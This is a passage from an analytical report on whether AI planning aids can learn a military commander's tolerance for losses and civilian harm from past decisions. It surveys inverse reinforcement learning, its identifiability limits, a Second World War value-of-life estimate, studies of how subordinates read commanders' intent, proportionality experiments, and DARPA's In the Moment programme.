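Here β is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, *p* is the chance of each next situation, and *V* is the value of being in it. The noisy choice rule works as before, with *Q* in place of expected utility. The analyst tries a reward function, works out how someone with those rewards would behave, compares that behavior with the record, and adjusts the reward function.

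The method works at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. A commander's file might hold a few hundred decisions, but the shortage of data is not the deepest problem. Choices reveal only the differences between the values of the available actions, and many reward functions produce the same differences. If *r* explains the behaviour, so does any *r′* of this form:

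$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function *h* can assign any number to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

The formula describes two kinds of commander whom a planning aid could confuse. Suppose one commander counts a penalty of 1 point for every week without the bomber, and discounts each later week by 10%, so β is 0.9. If no replacement ever comes, the penalty for losing the bomber this week is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9 points. Another commander doesn't mind the later weeks but counts a single penalty of 9 points when the enemy shoots the bomber down. The two make identical decisions while there are no replacements. Then the factory starts replacing lost bombers after one week. The first commander's penalty for a loss falls to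 0.9 points, while the second's is still 9. An aid that learned only from the first months of the campaign, before replacements began, could not tell these two commanders apart, just as it could not tell apart Seymour's two reasons for a "low" limit.

Rawat and Rust give an example of how this can go wrong. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to copy expert movement, using a method whose learned reward also absorbed the conditions of training. When they disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely. When they instead used a method designed to separate the reward from those conditions, the robot developed a new way of crawling. However, the second method is guaranteed to separate them exactly only when the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the situation, which excludes most decisions about risk.

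### Telling caution from pessimism

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are risk-neutral, so it can't measure their attitude to risk directly. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) presents a version that can. It extends earlier work by Majumdar and Pavone, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

They had reasons not to rely on expected utility. In the formula above, a mild aversion to moderate losses becomes an absurd aversion to large ones. The commander with a λ of 0.25 accepts up to an 11.4% risk of losing a bomber worth 4 for a target worth 1. If both stakes are ten times larger, the limit falls to about 1 in 24,000. Expected utility also ignores people's tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. A commander may accept a 10% estimate based on weeks of radar tracking but reject the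 same figure when it is a guess.

Singh and colleagues instead use a family of risk measures that range from the average loss to the worst case. The best-known member is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Z \mid Z \ge v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\,]$$

*Z* is the loss, and *v* is the threshold that separates the worst share, α, of outcomes from the rest. Suppose one plan is certain to lose two aircraft out of ten, while another has a 10% chance of losing all ten and otherwise loses none. The gamble is better on average, because it loses one aircraft instead of two, but it is worse when judged by the worst tenth of outcomes, where it loses all ten. The two plans tie when α is 0.5, since the worst half of the gamble's outcomes loses an average of two. A commander who takes the gamble therefore has an α of at least 0.5,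 and one who refuses it has an α of at most 0.5.

The commander at exactly 0.5 can be described another way. The gamble would also lose an average of two aircraft if the chance of disaster were 20% instead of 10%. A commander who believes the staff's 10% but judges plans by the worst half of outcomes would therefore make the same choice here as a risk-neutral commander who privately doubles the estimate. This follows from a general theorem, used by Singh and colleagues, that every risk measure in their family equals the worst average loss over some set of probability estimates. The theorem makes the calculations easier and lets one model cover both dislike of risk and distrust of the odds. It also means that caution and pessimism can be mathematically interchangeable, which matters to anyone trying to infer a commander's tolerance.

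In a test of the method, ten people played a driving game in which they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. A minute of data per player was enough to reproduce driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral, and the method predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. This is good evidence that modelling risk attitudes improves prediction. But the simulator recorded a continuous stream of decisions and the conditions of each one, while a mission file contains far fewer decisions and often leaves out what the commander believed.

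### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume that people pursue their goals reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a goal combined with a "planner", meaning whatever turns the goal into actions, including the person's biases and errors. They proved that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

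The five bomber decisions fit a commander who wants to protect aircraft and plans sensibly. They equally fit one who wants to lose aircraft but plans so badly that every decision works against that goal. They also fit a commander who wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the goal and the planner. The explanation in which the commander wants to lose aircraft is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because the program needs only two extra minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner. The explanation in which the commander has a fixed list is among the simplest. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to describe a person's particular biases in detail, though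 Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Watching the same person in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, since the mistakes can change with the situation.

Any staff officer would reject the idea that the commander wants to lose bombers, but only by relying on assumptions about people that no record of behaviour contains. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Their result is more troubling when both explanations of a decision are plausible. A commander who halves the staff's estimates may know something about the enemy's missiles that the staff does not, in which case a planning aid should halve them too. Or the commander may be overconfident, in which case the aid should warn the commander. The decisions are the same in both cases, so someone has to specify what counts as a mistake.

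In practice, analysts work from a model of how people choose that is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when the standard models tolerate such errors and when they lead to false conclusions about a person's goals. They think nobody will ever fully remove the ambiguity or the errors, except possibly in very narrow domains. A wrong account of someone's goals may do no harm in software that only has to imitate that person, but it matters when the aim is to find out what the person wants, as it would be for an aid meant to learn a commander's tolerance and apply it to new missions.

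Skalse and Abate also point to work by Freedman and colleagues on errors about which options a person had. Such errors can make the inference catastrophically wrong. In the bomber example, software that doesn't account for the ban on the missions will mistake the commander's obedience for caution. Learning the prohibitions themselves from behaviour is a separate problem. In an experiment, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred goals, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. An analyst can therefore benefit from improving the model even without getting it exactly right.

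### What would narrow the answer

The impossibility results apply to a record of behaviour with nothing added, but a headquarters can usually add something, such as more varied decisions. In the invented record, the refused targets may have been less valuable as well as more dangerous, so nobody can tell whether value or danger led the commander to refuse them. Refusing a full-value target at 15% risk would put the commander's limit between 8% and 15%, and approving it would put the limit between 15% and 30%.

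Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that decisions observed in two environments are enough to determine a reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The months with and without replacement bombers might count as two such environments. With limited data, the estimate's accuracy depends on how much the environments differ, so a small change in the supply of bombers would not help much.

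A newer result deals with risk attitudes specifically. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, keep the task separate from the attitude to risk. They assume that a person maximises the expected utility of the total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

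The reward *r* describes the task, and the curve *U* describes the attitude to risk. As rewards grow, the curve flattens for a risk-averse person and steepens for a risk-seeker. Even if the analyst already knows *r*, observing someone in a single setting does not determine *U*. Lazzati and Metelli proved that two curves can explain the same behaviour equally well in one setting but have no best plan in common in another. They also proved that the optimal plans for every possible setting would determine the curve uniquely. No headquarters will ever have that much information, but it can expect varied missions to narrow the set of candidate curves, provided the commander's attitude to risk stays the same throughout.

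That condition is hard to meet, since NATO doctrine expects the appetite for risk to change during an operation. But some of the change may only be apparent. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-stage task with monetary rewards, and ten gave choices that depended on how much they had already collected. A commander might likewise accept more risk after a successful week without any change in the underlying curve. Software that ignores earlier results would wrongly classify this as inconsistency. The sample was tiny and the participants were not officers, but most of them showed the effect even in a very small task.

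If commanders wrote down their own estimate of the loss probability before each decision, an analyst could see whether they were halving the staff's figures. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues that instead inferred professional tennis players' beliefs from their choices. This was possible because the server's goal was known and could be scored as one for winning the game and zero for losing it. The study attributed the players' poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs about their chances. If professionals can misjudge a situation they face constantly, an analyst should be wary of assuming that a commander's private estimates are accurate. In war, neither the goals nor the beliefs are known in advance, so someone has to measure one of them to infer the other.

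Analysts can also get a single answer by adding assumptions. A common one fixes the reward for one action in every situation, such as zero for keeping the bomber at home. Another is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Together with a known discount rate and a noise rule, these can determine the remaining rewards exactly. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the record perfectly, but its estimates and its predictions for new conditions may be wrong. Zero would be the wrong reward, for example, if keeping the bomber at home made an ally lose confidence in the commander. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation under several assumptions and report how much the estimated risk limit changes. Some predictions hardly depend on these assumptions. In two field experiments, models fitted to an untreated group accurately predicted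 how a treated group would behave. The approach can work under new conditions when its assumptions are approximately right.

The most direct remedy is to choose the decisions instead of waiting for them to occur. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) both apply this idea to risk attitudes. In the bomber example, the best question is about a mission at 11.5%, the middle of the uncertain range. If the commander answers consistently, each answer to a midpoint question halves the range, so three would reduce it from seven percentage points to less than one. The question can also state that the estimate is accurate, that the target has full value and that no ban applies, which rules out the other explanations for the commander's choice. By then the staff is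 close to asking the commander for the limit directly, and a mixture of questions and inference may suit a headquarters better than inference alone.

### An estimate from the Second World War

Researchers have tried to infer a military tolerance for loss from real decisions. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution*, estimated how much the U.S. government implicitly paid to avoid the death of one soldier in the Second World War. Their estimate describes a government's trade-off between money and lives, not one commander's limit for a mission, but inferring that limit from past decisions would have the same structure.

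A division with many tanks cost more money, while one with many infantrymen exposed more people to enemy fire. If the government kept adding tanks until the next life saved would cost more than it thought a life was worth, the price of the last life saved reveals that value:

$$V = -\frac{\partial C}{\partial F}$$

*C* is the cost of achieving a given level of success in battle, and *F* is the number of American deaths. Rohlfs and colleagues estimated the slope by comparing armoured, infantry and airborne divisions before and after the Army reorganised them during the war. They used data on all 67 American divisions sent to the Western Front and on 144,534 deaths in U.S. ground divisions, along with detailed records of 162 engagements. They controlled for terrain, weather, enemy forces and other factors, because a division with harder tasks would lose more soldiers whatever its equipment.

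Their preferred estimates, in 2009 dollars, are zero to 0.5 million dollars for an infantryman's life and 2 million to 6 million for the life of a soldier in an armoured division. Young American men in the 1940s valued their own lives at 1 million to 2 million, judging by how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. If the estimates are taken at face value, the same government valued a life in a tank division at least four times as highly as a life in the infantry.

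That would be a strange preference, and Rohlfs and colleagues do not fully accept it. They suggest that part of the gap reflects the greater experience of armoured troops. They also think the government came to regard its original allocation as a mistake. In September 1943 the Army cut the standard armoured division from 390 tanks to 263 and from 14,643 troops to 10,937. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate, from the forces divisions actually had in battle, that the cost of deploying an armoured division for about 11 months fell from 5.1 billion dollars to 2.9 billion, with little increase in deaths. The Army later enlarged the airborne division, which prevented many deaths at a low cost.

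Both reforms are evidence against the assumption behind the inference, that the government was already balancing money against lives correctly. If it had been, it should not have been able to save so much of either with so little sacrifice. It may instead have misjudged what tanks could do, just as a commander can misjudge the danger to a bomber. The calculation gives the same result whether the government placed a low value on infantrymen's lives or was wrong about how to protect them.

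The estimates also shift with the statistical method. In one set of regressions, the cost per life saved was 1.4 million dollars with few controls, 1.9 million with more, and about 0.5 million when the researchers also controlled for the month, location and enemy division. In another comparison, adding controls produced results that made no sense for a government that cared about winning. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this and present their value of life as conditional on the government having acted as if it balanced costs and benefits. Their data are far richer than the records most headquarters keep of their own decisions. Even so, software trained on the Army's choices before September 1943 would have learned to spend heavily on protecting tank crews and very little on protecting infantrymen. It would have treated this imbalance as policy when the Army was about to correct it.

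## Do staff planners' past decisions show what the commander would accept?

Staff planners write most of a headquarters' documents, but the commander sets the risk limit. A planning aid that learns from these documents therefore learns mainly from planners' estimates of that limit. At best, the planners' choices show what they believed the commander would accept. The few experiments on how well subordinates understand their commanders suggest that such beliefs are often wrong.

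### What the files contain

Suppose a brigade staff has to get a battalion across a river, and the planners sketch five crossings. They drop one because no road leads to it, and another because the operations officer says the colonel would never risk the bridging company so early. The colonel looks at the remaining three, asks a couple of questions, moves the start time forward by two hours and approves the second option.

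| Document | What it records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on courses of action | The three crossings the colonel saw | The two the staff had already dropped |
| Risk worksheet | Hazards, controls and residual risk | Whether the colonel believed the ratings |
| Collateral damage estimate | Expected civilian harm from a strike | How the colonel weighed that harm |
| Approval or refusal | The decision and who made it | The reasons, and any spoken conditions |

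A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian deaths and destruction that a strike would cause. Militaries often use AI tools to help produce these estimates, according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank. A change in the estimates over the years may therefore come from new software. If an old tool overestimated deaths and its replacement does not, a commander whose limit has not changed will approve more strikes, and in the records will seem to have become more tolerant of civilian deaths.

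The level of approval a strike needs also affects the record of planners' decisions. An interviewee on New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) described a system in which a strike with 10 expected civilian deaths goes to a major, one with 100 to a colonel and one with 1,000 to a general, with military lawyers advising throughout. Under such a system, a planner in a hurry has a reason to redesign a strike to bring the estimate down from 11 to 9. A planning aid could infer the threshold from a cluster of strikes at 9, but not whether the major would have approved 11.

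JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) notes that some military manuals offer maximum ratios for weighing civilian deaths against a target's importance. Such a ratio would hide the commander's own limit, as the ban did in the bomber example.

### What never reaches the files

The crossing that the operations officer ruled out gives more information about the colonel's supposed limit than the three in the briefing, because it is the only one that somebody thought the colonel would refuse. The staff did not record it, and even if they had, the entry would still have been the operations officer's opinion of the colonel, who never heard about the option.

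Planners may also include options that they do not seriously propose. A staff has to show the commander several courses of action, and a planner who favours one can present it alongside a reckless plan and a timid one. When the commander rejects the reckless plan, software may treat the rejection as evidence of how much risk the commander will accept, although the plan may have had other flaws.

Much of a commander's guidance is spoken. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who studied how commanders communicate intent, described a brigade commander at the National Training Center who had written a long intent statement, most of which told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander later asked what the mission really required, the brigade commander answered in a few blunt sentences. Shattuck thought these expressed the intent much more clearly than the written statement, which is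 the version a planning aid would have had.

Commanders are especially likely to leave the outcomes they want to avoid out of their written intent. In *Command Intent*, a Canadian research collection edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), Colonel Bernd Horn defines commander's intent as a statement of the desired end-state "and acceptable risk". But in the same book, Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, cites a 1993 study by Gary Klein in which only five of 35 U.S. Army intent statements named any outcome that the commander did not want. Australian officers in a later survey rated such outcomes the least important of eight features of an intent statement. Unacceptable losses are one such outcome, so a limit on losses is probably among the things that commanders most often leave unwritten.

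### Planners propose what they expect to pass

A planner who wants a plan approved has to guess the limit and will probably keep a margin below it. In the simplest version, the planner puts forward a plan with a probability of loss *p* only if

$$p \le \hat{\tau} - m$$

where τ̂ is the planner's belief about the commander's limit and *m* is the margin. Suppose the commander would really accept 15%, but the planners believe the limit is 10% and keep a margin of two points. They never propose anything above 8%, and the commander approves all of it. After 200 missions, the files hold 200 approvals and no refusals. They show only that the limit is at least 8%.

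A new planner who reads those files may conclude that 8% is the most risk the commander will accept. If this planner also keeps a margin of two points, the riskiest proposals drop to 6%. The commander may not notice, because each plan submitted is acceptable. Planning software trained on the same files could speed up this decline by removing riskier plans before the planners see them.

Planners who overestimate the commander's risk limit tend to be corrected, because they soon propose a plan that is too dangerous and the commander refuses it, but those who underestimate it get no such signal unless the commander asks why the staff never proposes anything bolder. Old planning files are therefore more likely to understate a commander's tolerance than to overstate it, at least where planners fear refusal more than they fear missing an opportunity. A staff that admires boldness might overestimate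 the limit until the commander began refusing its plans.

Planners also have their own motives. One may favour the northern crossing because the southern one means rewriting the supply plan overnight. Even with complete records, the ambiguity between goals, beliefs and constraints described in the previous section would arise twice, once for the planner and once for the commander the planner was trying to satisfy.

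### How well subordinates read their commanders

If planners knew how their commander thought, a record of their beliefs would be nearly as good as a record of the commander's decisions. Shattuck, then a professor at West Point, tested something close to this in four active-duty battalions (two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry squadron) and published the results in 2000. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week with the staff to write a battalion order containing a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders. The company commanders thought the exercise was ordinary practice, and only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that Shattuck was studying intent.

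Shattuck next gave the battalion and company commanders two situation reports that upset the plan. In one, a company could not carry out its assigned task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described what they expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders described what they would do. The battalion commanders then compared those responses with their expectations. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

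The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%, matched their intent. Shattuck examined the reasoning behind those 17 and removed six. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and chosen the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all responses. Software that logged only actions would have counted the three coincidental matches as cases where the company commander understood the intent.

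The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no clear link between time served and success. Those who succeeded first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the written intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed mostly ignored the intent statement. A few waited for more information before acting, and some company and battalion commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

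Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 69% for the battalion commanders' count and from about 20% to 52% for Shattuck's stricter one. The real uncertainty is larger because the episodes were not independent, as four people did all the judging. Sixteen officers are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from long service. The study concerned intent in general, and nobody had to say how many vehicles the battalion commander would accept losing to hold the sector. Company commanders also work away from the headquarters, whereas staff planners may see their commander every day.

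In his chapter, Stewart makes the more basic criticism that the battalion commanders compared each response with the action they had expected, although an intent statement is supposed to leave room for several actions. Some of the 15 mismatches may therefore have been acceptable. Stewart also suspects that the three loose matches were within the commander's intent, and counting them would raise the total to 14 of 32, or 44%. His criticism applies even more strongly to a risk limit, because many different plans can fall within one. The useful figure for a planning aid would be the share of responses that the battalion commander would have refused as too dangerous. Shattuck did not measure that share, which could be much lower than 66%.

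Stewart reviews Shattuck's study of intent and seven others, none of which repeats Shattuck's design. In an Australian Army experiment, Peter Murphy had brigade commanders and their subordinates rank four possible reactions to an event. For one event, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but the example suggests that agreement among planners is not a reliable sign that they are right.

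Andrew Leggatt ran a larger test during a multinational headquarters experiment, asking more than 100 participants whether short statements about the commander's intent were true or false. The commander, a U.S. Marine Corps major general, helped write the statements. Philip Farrell, who analysed the same experiment, put the participants' accuracy at about 70%, with no improvement over the four days of measurement. Guessing would have given about 50% if half the statements were true.

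In Leggatt's test, the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. This skill matters for judging risk, because knowing a commander's limits means knowing what the commander does not want. Participants in non-English-speaking countries were less accurate but just as confident, so a planner's confidence may be a poor guide to which entries in an allied headquarters' files to trust.

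### Judging harm to civilians

In experiments on proportionality, the legal rule against excessive civilian harm, officers and lawyers broadly agree on which facts matter but disagree about how much harm is too much. They disagree even though they all study the same rule, which might seem a clearer guide than a commander's intent.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, gave 331 Israeli legal experts a military plan to kill terrorist operatives. About half were master's students in law and the rest were lawyers in the public and private sectors. Each read one of 16 versions, chosen at random, which differed in the purpose of the operation and the danger to other people. The experts were 20 percentage points more likely to judge a plan proportional if it was meant to prevent an attack than if it was meant to punish a past one. Once the plan had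 ruled out an arrest, moving the target's car out of a city added about 24 points. The severity of the attack that the operation would prevent made no reliable difference, which surprised the researchers because severity should be central to judging proportionality.

Political views mattered at least as much. The average probability of judging a plan proportional was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% in the political centre and 52.1% among doves. Because political views cannot be randomly assigned, other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Hawks and doves started from different places, but changes in the facts shifted their judgments in the same direction and by similar amounts. Software trained on all their answers could therefore learn that an empty road is better than a crowded street and still put the line between acceptable and excessive in the wrong place for a particular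 lawyer.

The form of the question also changed the answers. About 76% of the judgements were favourable when the test was a single question about balancing harm against advantage. Only about half of the plans passed when the lawyers also had to find the goal worthy, the plan effective and the harm as small as practicable. If a headquarters redesigned its approval form, its approval rate could change in a similar way even if what its officers thought acceptable stayed the same.

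Those participants were all lawyers from one country. For *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) studied 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 lay U.S. citizens (figures from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*). Participants considered two wartime scenarios and answered questions about what civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts, which the laypeople did less well. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement on their answers.

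Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, so a planning aid trained on one army's files might misjudge what commanders in an allied army would accept. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that experts could supply the coefficient that turns a target's military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths, but he concluded that "[n]obody can actually say what this number should be." *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up, cites the disagreement as grounds for serious doubt that experts can offer practical guidance in real cases. Each officer may still be consistent, however, so software might learn the number a particular colonel uses if it has enough of that colonel's own decisions.

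In newer research on the public, Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler ran six studies in Israel and the United States for *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*. Most of these studies asked participants for the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable in a strike on an enemy headquarters, according to Petrova (2026) in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*. People on the right gave higher numbers than people on the left, whether the enemy was a real country or an invented one.

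In the last of the six, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their political group accepted or opposed civilian casualties. The data changed what participants believed about their group but did not change their own judgements. If planners are similar, they can learn their colonel's standard without adopting it. A proposal in the files might then reflect the colonel's standard or the planner's own, depending on whether the planner was trying to please the colonel or to do what seemed right.

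### Whether one officer's attitude is stable

A headquarters could avoid the differences between people by studying only one commander. But this would work only if the commander's attitude to risk stayed much the same from one decision to the next, or varied in ways the software could track.

The wording of a briefing can change how much risk a commander accepts. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Suppose a commander with ten vehicles can choose a safe plan or a gamble. One planner says the safe plan saves six vehicles, and another says it loses four. The plan is the same, but the theory predicts that the commander is more likely to gamble after the second briefing. If software stored only the figures, and not how they were presented, this difference would look like inconsistency.

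Roblyer (2009) built the idea into a model of targeting decisions for two experiments with military officers and defence civilians. The inputs are the target's value, the expected civilian casualties and whether the decision-maker's side is winning or losing. In this model, a commander can weigh the same target and casualties differently depending on whether their side is winning, so a record of targets and casualties would also need to show how the war was going at the time of each decision. Software that interprets the record could add its own distortion. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models are also affected by framing, and far more so in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

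*Risk, decision frames, and experience* (Hayden and Thomas, 1982) reports a survey of about 300 U.S. Army officers on hypothetical choices in combat, finance and their careers. The officers took more risk in combat decisions than in financial ones, which is a reason not to base a commander's risk limit on a questionnaire about money. Senior officers also tended to take somewhat more risk than junior ones. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether officers take more risk as they are promoted or the Army promotes those who already do. In either case, planners are usually junior to their commander, so they would tend to be too cautious on the commander's behalf if they judged a plan by their own standards. The survey is more than forty years old, and the difference between ranks may not hold today.

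Combat may also change people's attitudes to risk, but the evidence is mixed. *Combat makes for gun-shy investors, study says* (Kelley, 2012) describes work by the economists Vicki Bogan and David Just, who found that veterans who had seen combat were 14% to 18% less likely than other veterans to hold risky assets such as stocks, but no different in holding safe ones such as Treasury bonds. If Hayden and Thomas are right that officers treat money and combat differently, an officer who invests cautiously may still take bold risks in command.

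Studies disagree about whether war makes people more or less averse to risk. *Stability of risk and time preferences after a military mission in Afghanistan*, which uses a survey of Danish soldiers, cites one earlier study in which exposure to war made people less risk-averse and two in which it made them more risk-averse. Research reviewed in *Dimensions of operational stress and forms of unacceptable risk taking* links operational stress to reckless driving, drinking and a false feeling of "post-combat invincibility". Much of that behaviour occurs after the operation rather than during planning. An analyst who wanted to adjust a commander's estimated risk limit after a hard deployment would not know whether to raise or lower it.

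A measured attitude to risk still has some value. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, found that people's measured risk preferences are strongly related to what they do about health, addiction and money. But they also found that ignoring two less familiar preferences, prudence and temperance, can lead to wrong conclusions. Prudence is, roughly, a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is well off. Temperance is a dislike of adding one independent risk to another. Two commanders might both accept a 10% chance of losing a bomber when nothing else is at risk, but only one of them might still accept it when a tanker is also in danger. A planning aid that stored a single percentage for each commander could not represent this difference.

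### Averaging over planners and commanders

A few hundred decisions by one person is a lot to ask of any headquarters, so a developer will be tempted to combine records. Combining several planners who served the same commander helps with some errors and not with others. Suppose each planner's belief about the limit differs from the truth by a shared error *b*, common to the whole staff, and a personal error with spread *s*. The typical error of an average over *n* planners is then

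$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Averaging planners' estimates does not remove the errors they share. If the whole staff underestimates the commander's limit by four percentage points, and individual beliefs vary by another three, one planner is typically wrong by 5 points, an average of ten by 4.1, and an average of a hundred by 4.0. Shared errors seem likely among people who sit in the same office, read the same files and hear the same stories about what the commander once refused. Murphy's three subordinates, who agreed with one another but not with their superior, may have had this problem.

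Combining the decisions of successive commanders can produce a limit that none of them held. Suppose the first consistently accepts up to a 5% chance of loss and the second up to 20%, and both see the same number of missions, with risks spread evenly between zero and 25%. In the combined record, missions below 5% are always approved, those above 20% never are, and those in between are approved half the time. Software that fits a single limit will put it near 12.5%. It will then wrongly predict that the first commander would approve missions between 5% and 12.5%, and that the second would refuse those between 12.5% and 20%. These errors cover 30% of each commander's missions.

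The software would also treat the disagreement between the two commanders as noise and model them as one inconsistent officer. Labelling each decision with the name of the person who made it would solve this, but would divide the data into smaller sets. As a compromise, the software could learn how much each fact should matter from everyone's decisions, and learn only each commander's limit from that commander's own decisions. The Israeli lawyers' answers fit this approach quite well, since hawks and doves responded to the facts in similar ways. The software would still need enough borderline decisions from each new commander to find the limit, and would have none in the first weeks.

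### The case for learning routine decisions

Planners' decisions may be more regular than the experiments suggest, because Army officers attend the same schools, score hazards on the same grid and often plan the same kind of mission many times. Planning a supply convoy that travels the same road every Tuesday requires little knowledge of the commander's deeper values. After fifty such convoys, the staff probably knows how many escorts the commander wants, and software could learn that too.

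Working closely together also seems to help. Leggatt's best teams were those nearest the commander. In a later multinational experiment that Stewart describes, observers rated understanding of orders higher in a headquarters in one place than in a dispersed one at five of six points. Both headquarters improved during the exercise.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to speed this up with 166 U.S. soldiers in 49 teams. In each team, a leader acting as company commander talked the others through two invented scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes, changing the details with "what if" questions and explaining which answers fit the leader's intent. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before, and 70% of participants reported learning something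 about the leader's intent.

There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the questionnaire twice. Some teams consisted of captains on a course, with a leader picked at random, and one of the two scenarios each team discussed was social rather than tactical. The result still makes it plausible that a commander and staff can align their expectations in an afternoon, whereas Shattuck saw no clear benefit from months of service. The difference may be that Orvis and colleagues had the leaders explain their reasoning. A planning aid that reads old worksheets has a record of what staff decided over months of service, but not the commander's explanations.

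Any claim that software has learned routine decisions needs a careful test, because commanders probably approve most of what a competent staff brings them. If a commander approves 95 convoys out of 100, a program that always predicts approval is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong about all five refusals and has learned nothing about how much risk the commander will accept. A fair test would score the refusals and the borderline approvals separately. It would also include plans the staff dropped before the briefing, with the commander's opinion of each.

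Software that passed such a test could draft the convoy's worksheet and point out when this Tuesday's plan differs from the usual one. It would have less evidence about the river crossing, where the ground, the stakes and perhaps the commander are new. At five refusals per hundred convoys, a weekly convoy produces two or three refusals a year, so the commander may well have changed posts before the software had ten refusals to learn from.

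## What happened when AI systems were built to match a person's attitude to risk?

Operational records contain few refusals, so most researchers who want software to match a person's attitude to risk ask that person to choose between options in invented scenarios. They turn the answers into a score and give it to the software as a target. The largest effort of this kind is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its teams have worked mainly on medical triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). They have not tried to infer from operational records how much risk a commander will accept.

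In earlier models of individual commanders, people set much of the personality by hand. By 2001 JWARS, a U.S. campaign simulation, had a commander behaviour model in which leadership traits influenced the choice of course of action. Analysts entered the traits, and the model learned nothing from real officers' decisions. In 2017 Eugene Santos and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to an online naval warfare game, estimating from a player's moves how much the player valued each action. But they chose in advance which decision-making styles to look for (rational, intuitive and spontaneous), and these describe how someone reaches a decision, not how much loss they will accept.

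In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" to fight simulated wars without a human in charge. The software gained experience from the simulations, but the researchers set its personality. By default it was a calm and seasoned officer, and they could adjust this, though anyone who wanted a bolder commander would have had to define "bolder" first.

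### How In the Moment measures a person

According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme's hypothesis is that people will more willingly delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that can be aligned with them. "Aligned" means adjusted to the person's decision-maker attributes. These are measurable tendencies, such as a person's values and how they handle uncertainty, that shape a choice when experts disagree about the right answer. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes and is looking for ones that predict trust. An attribute could predict trust without being much use for setting a risk limit.

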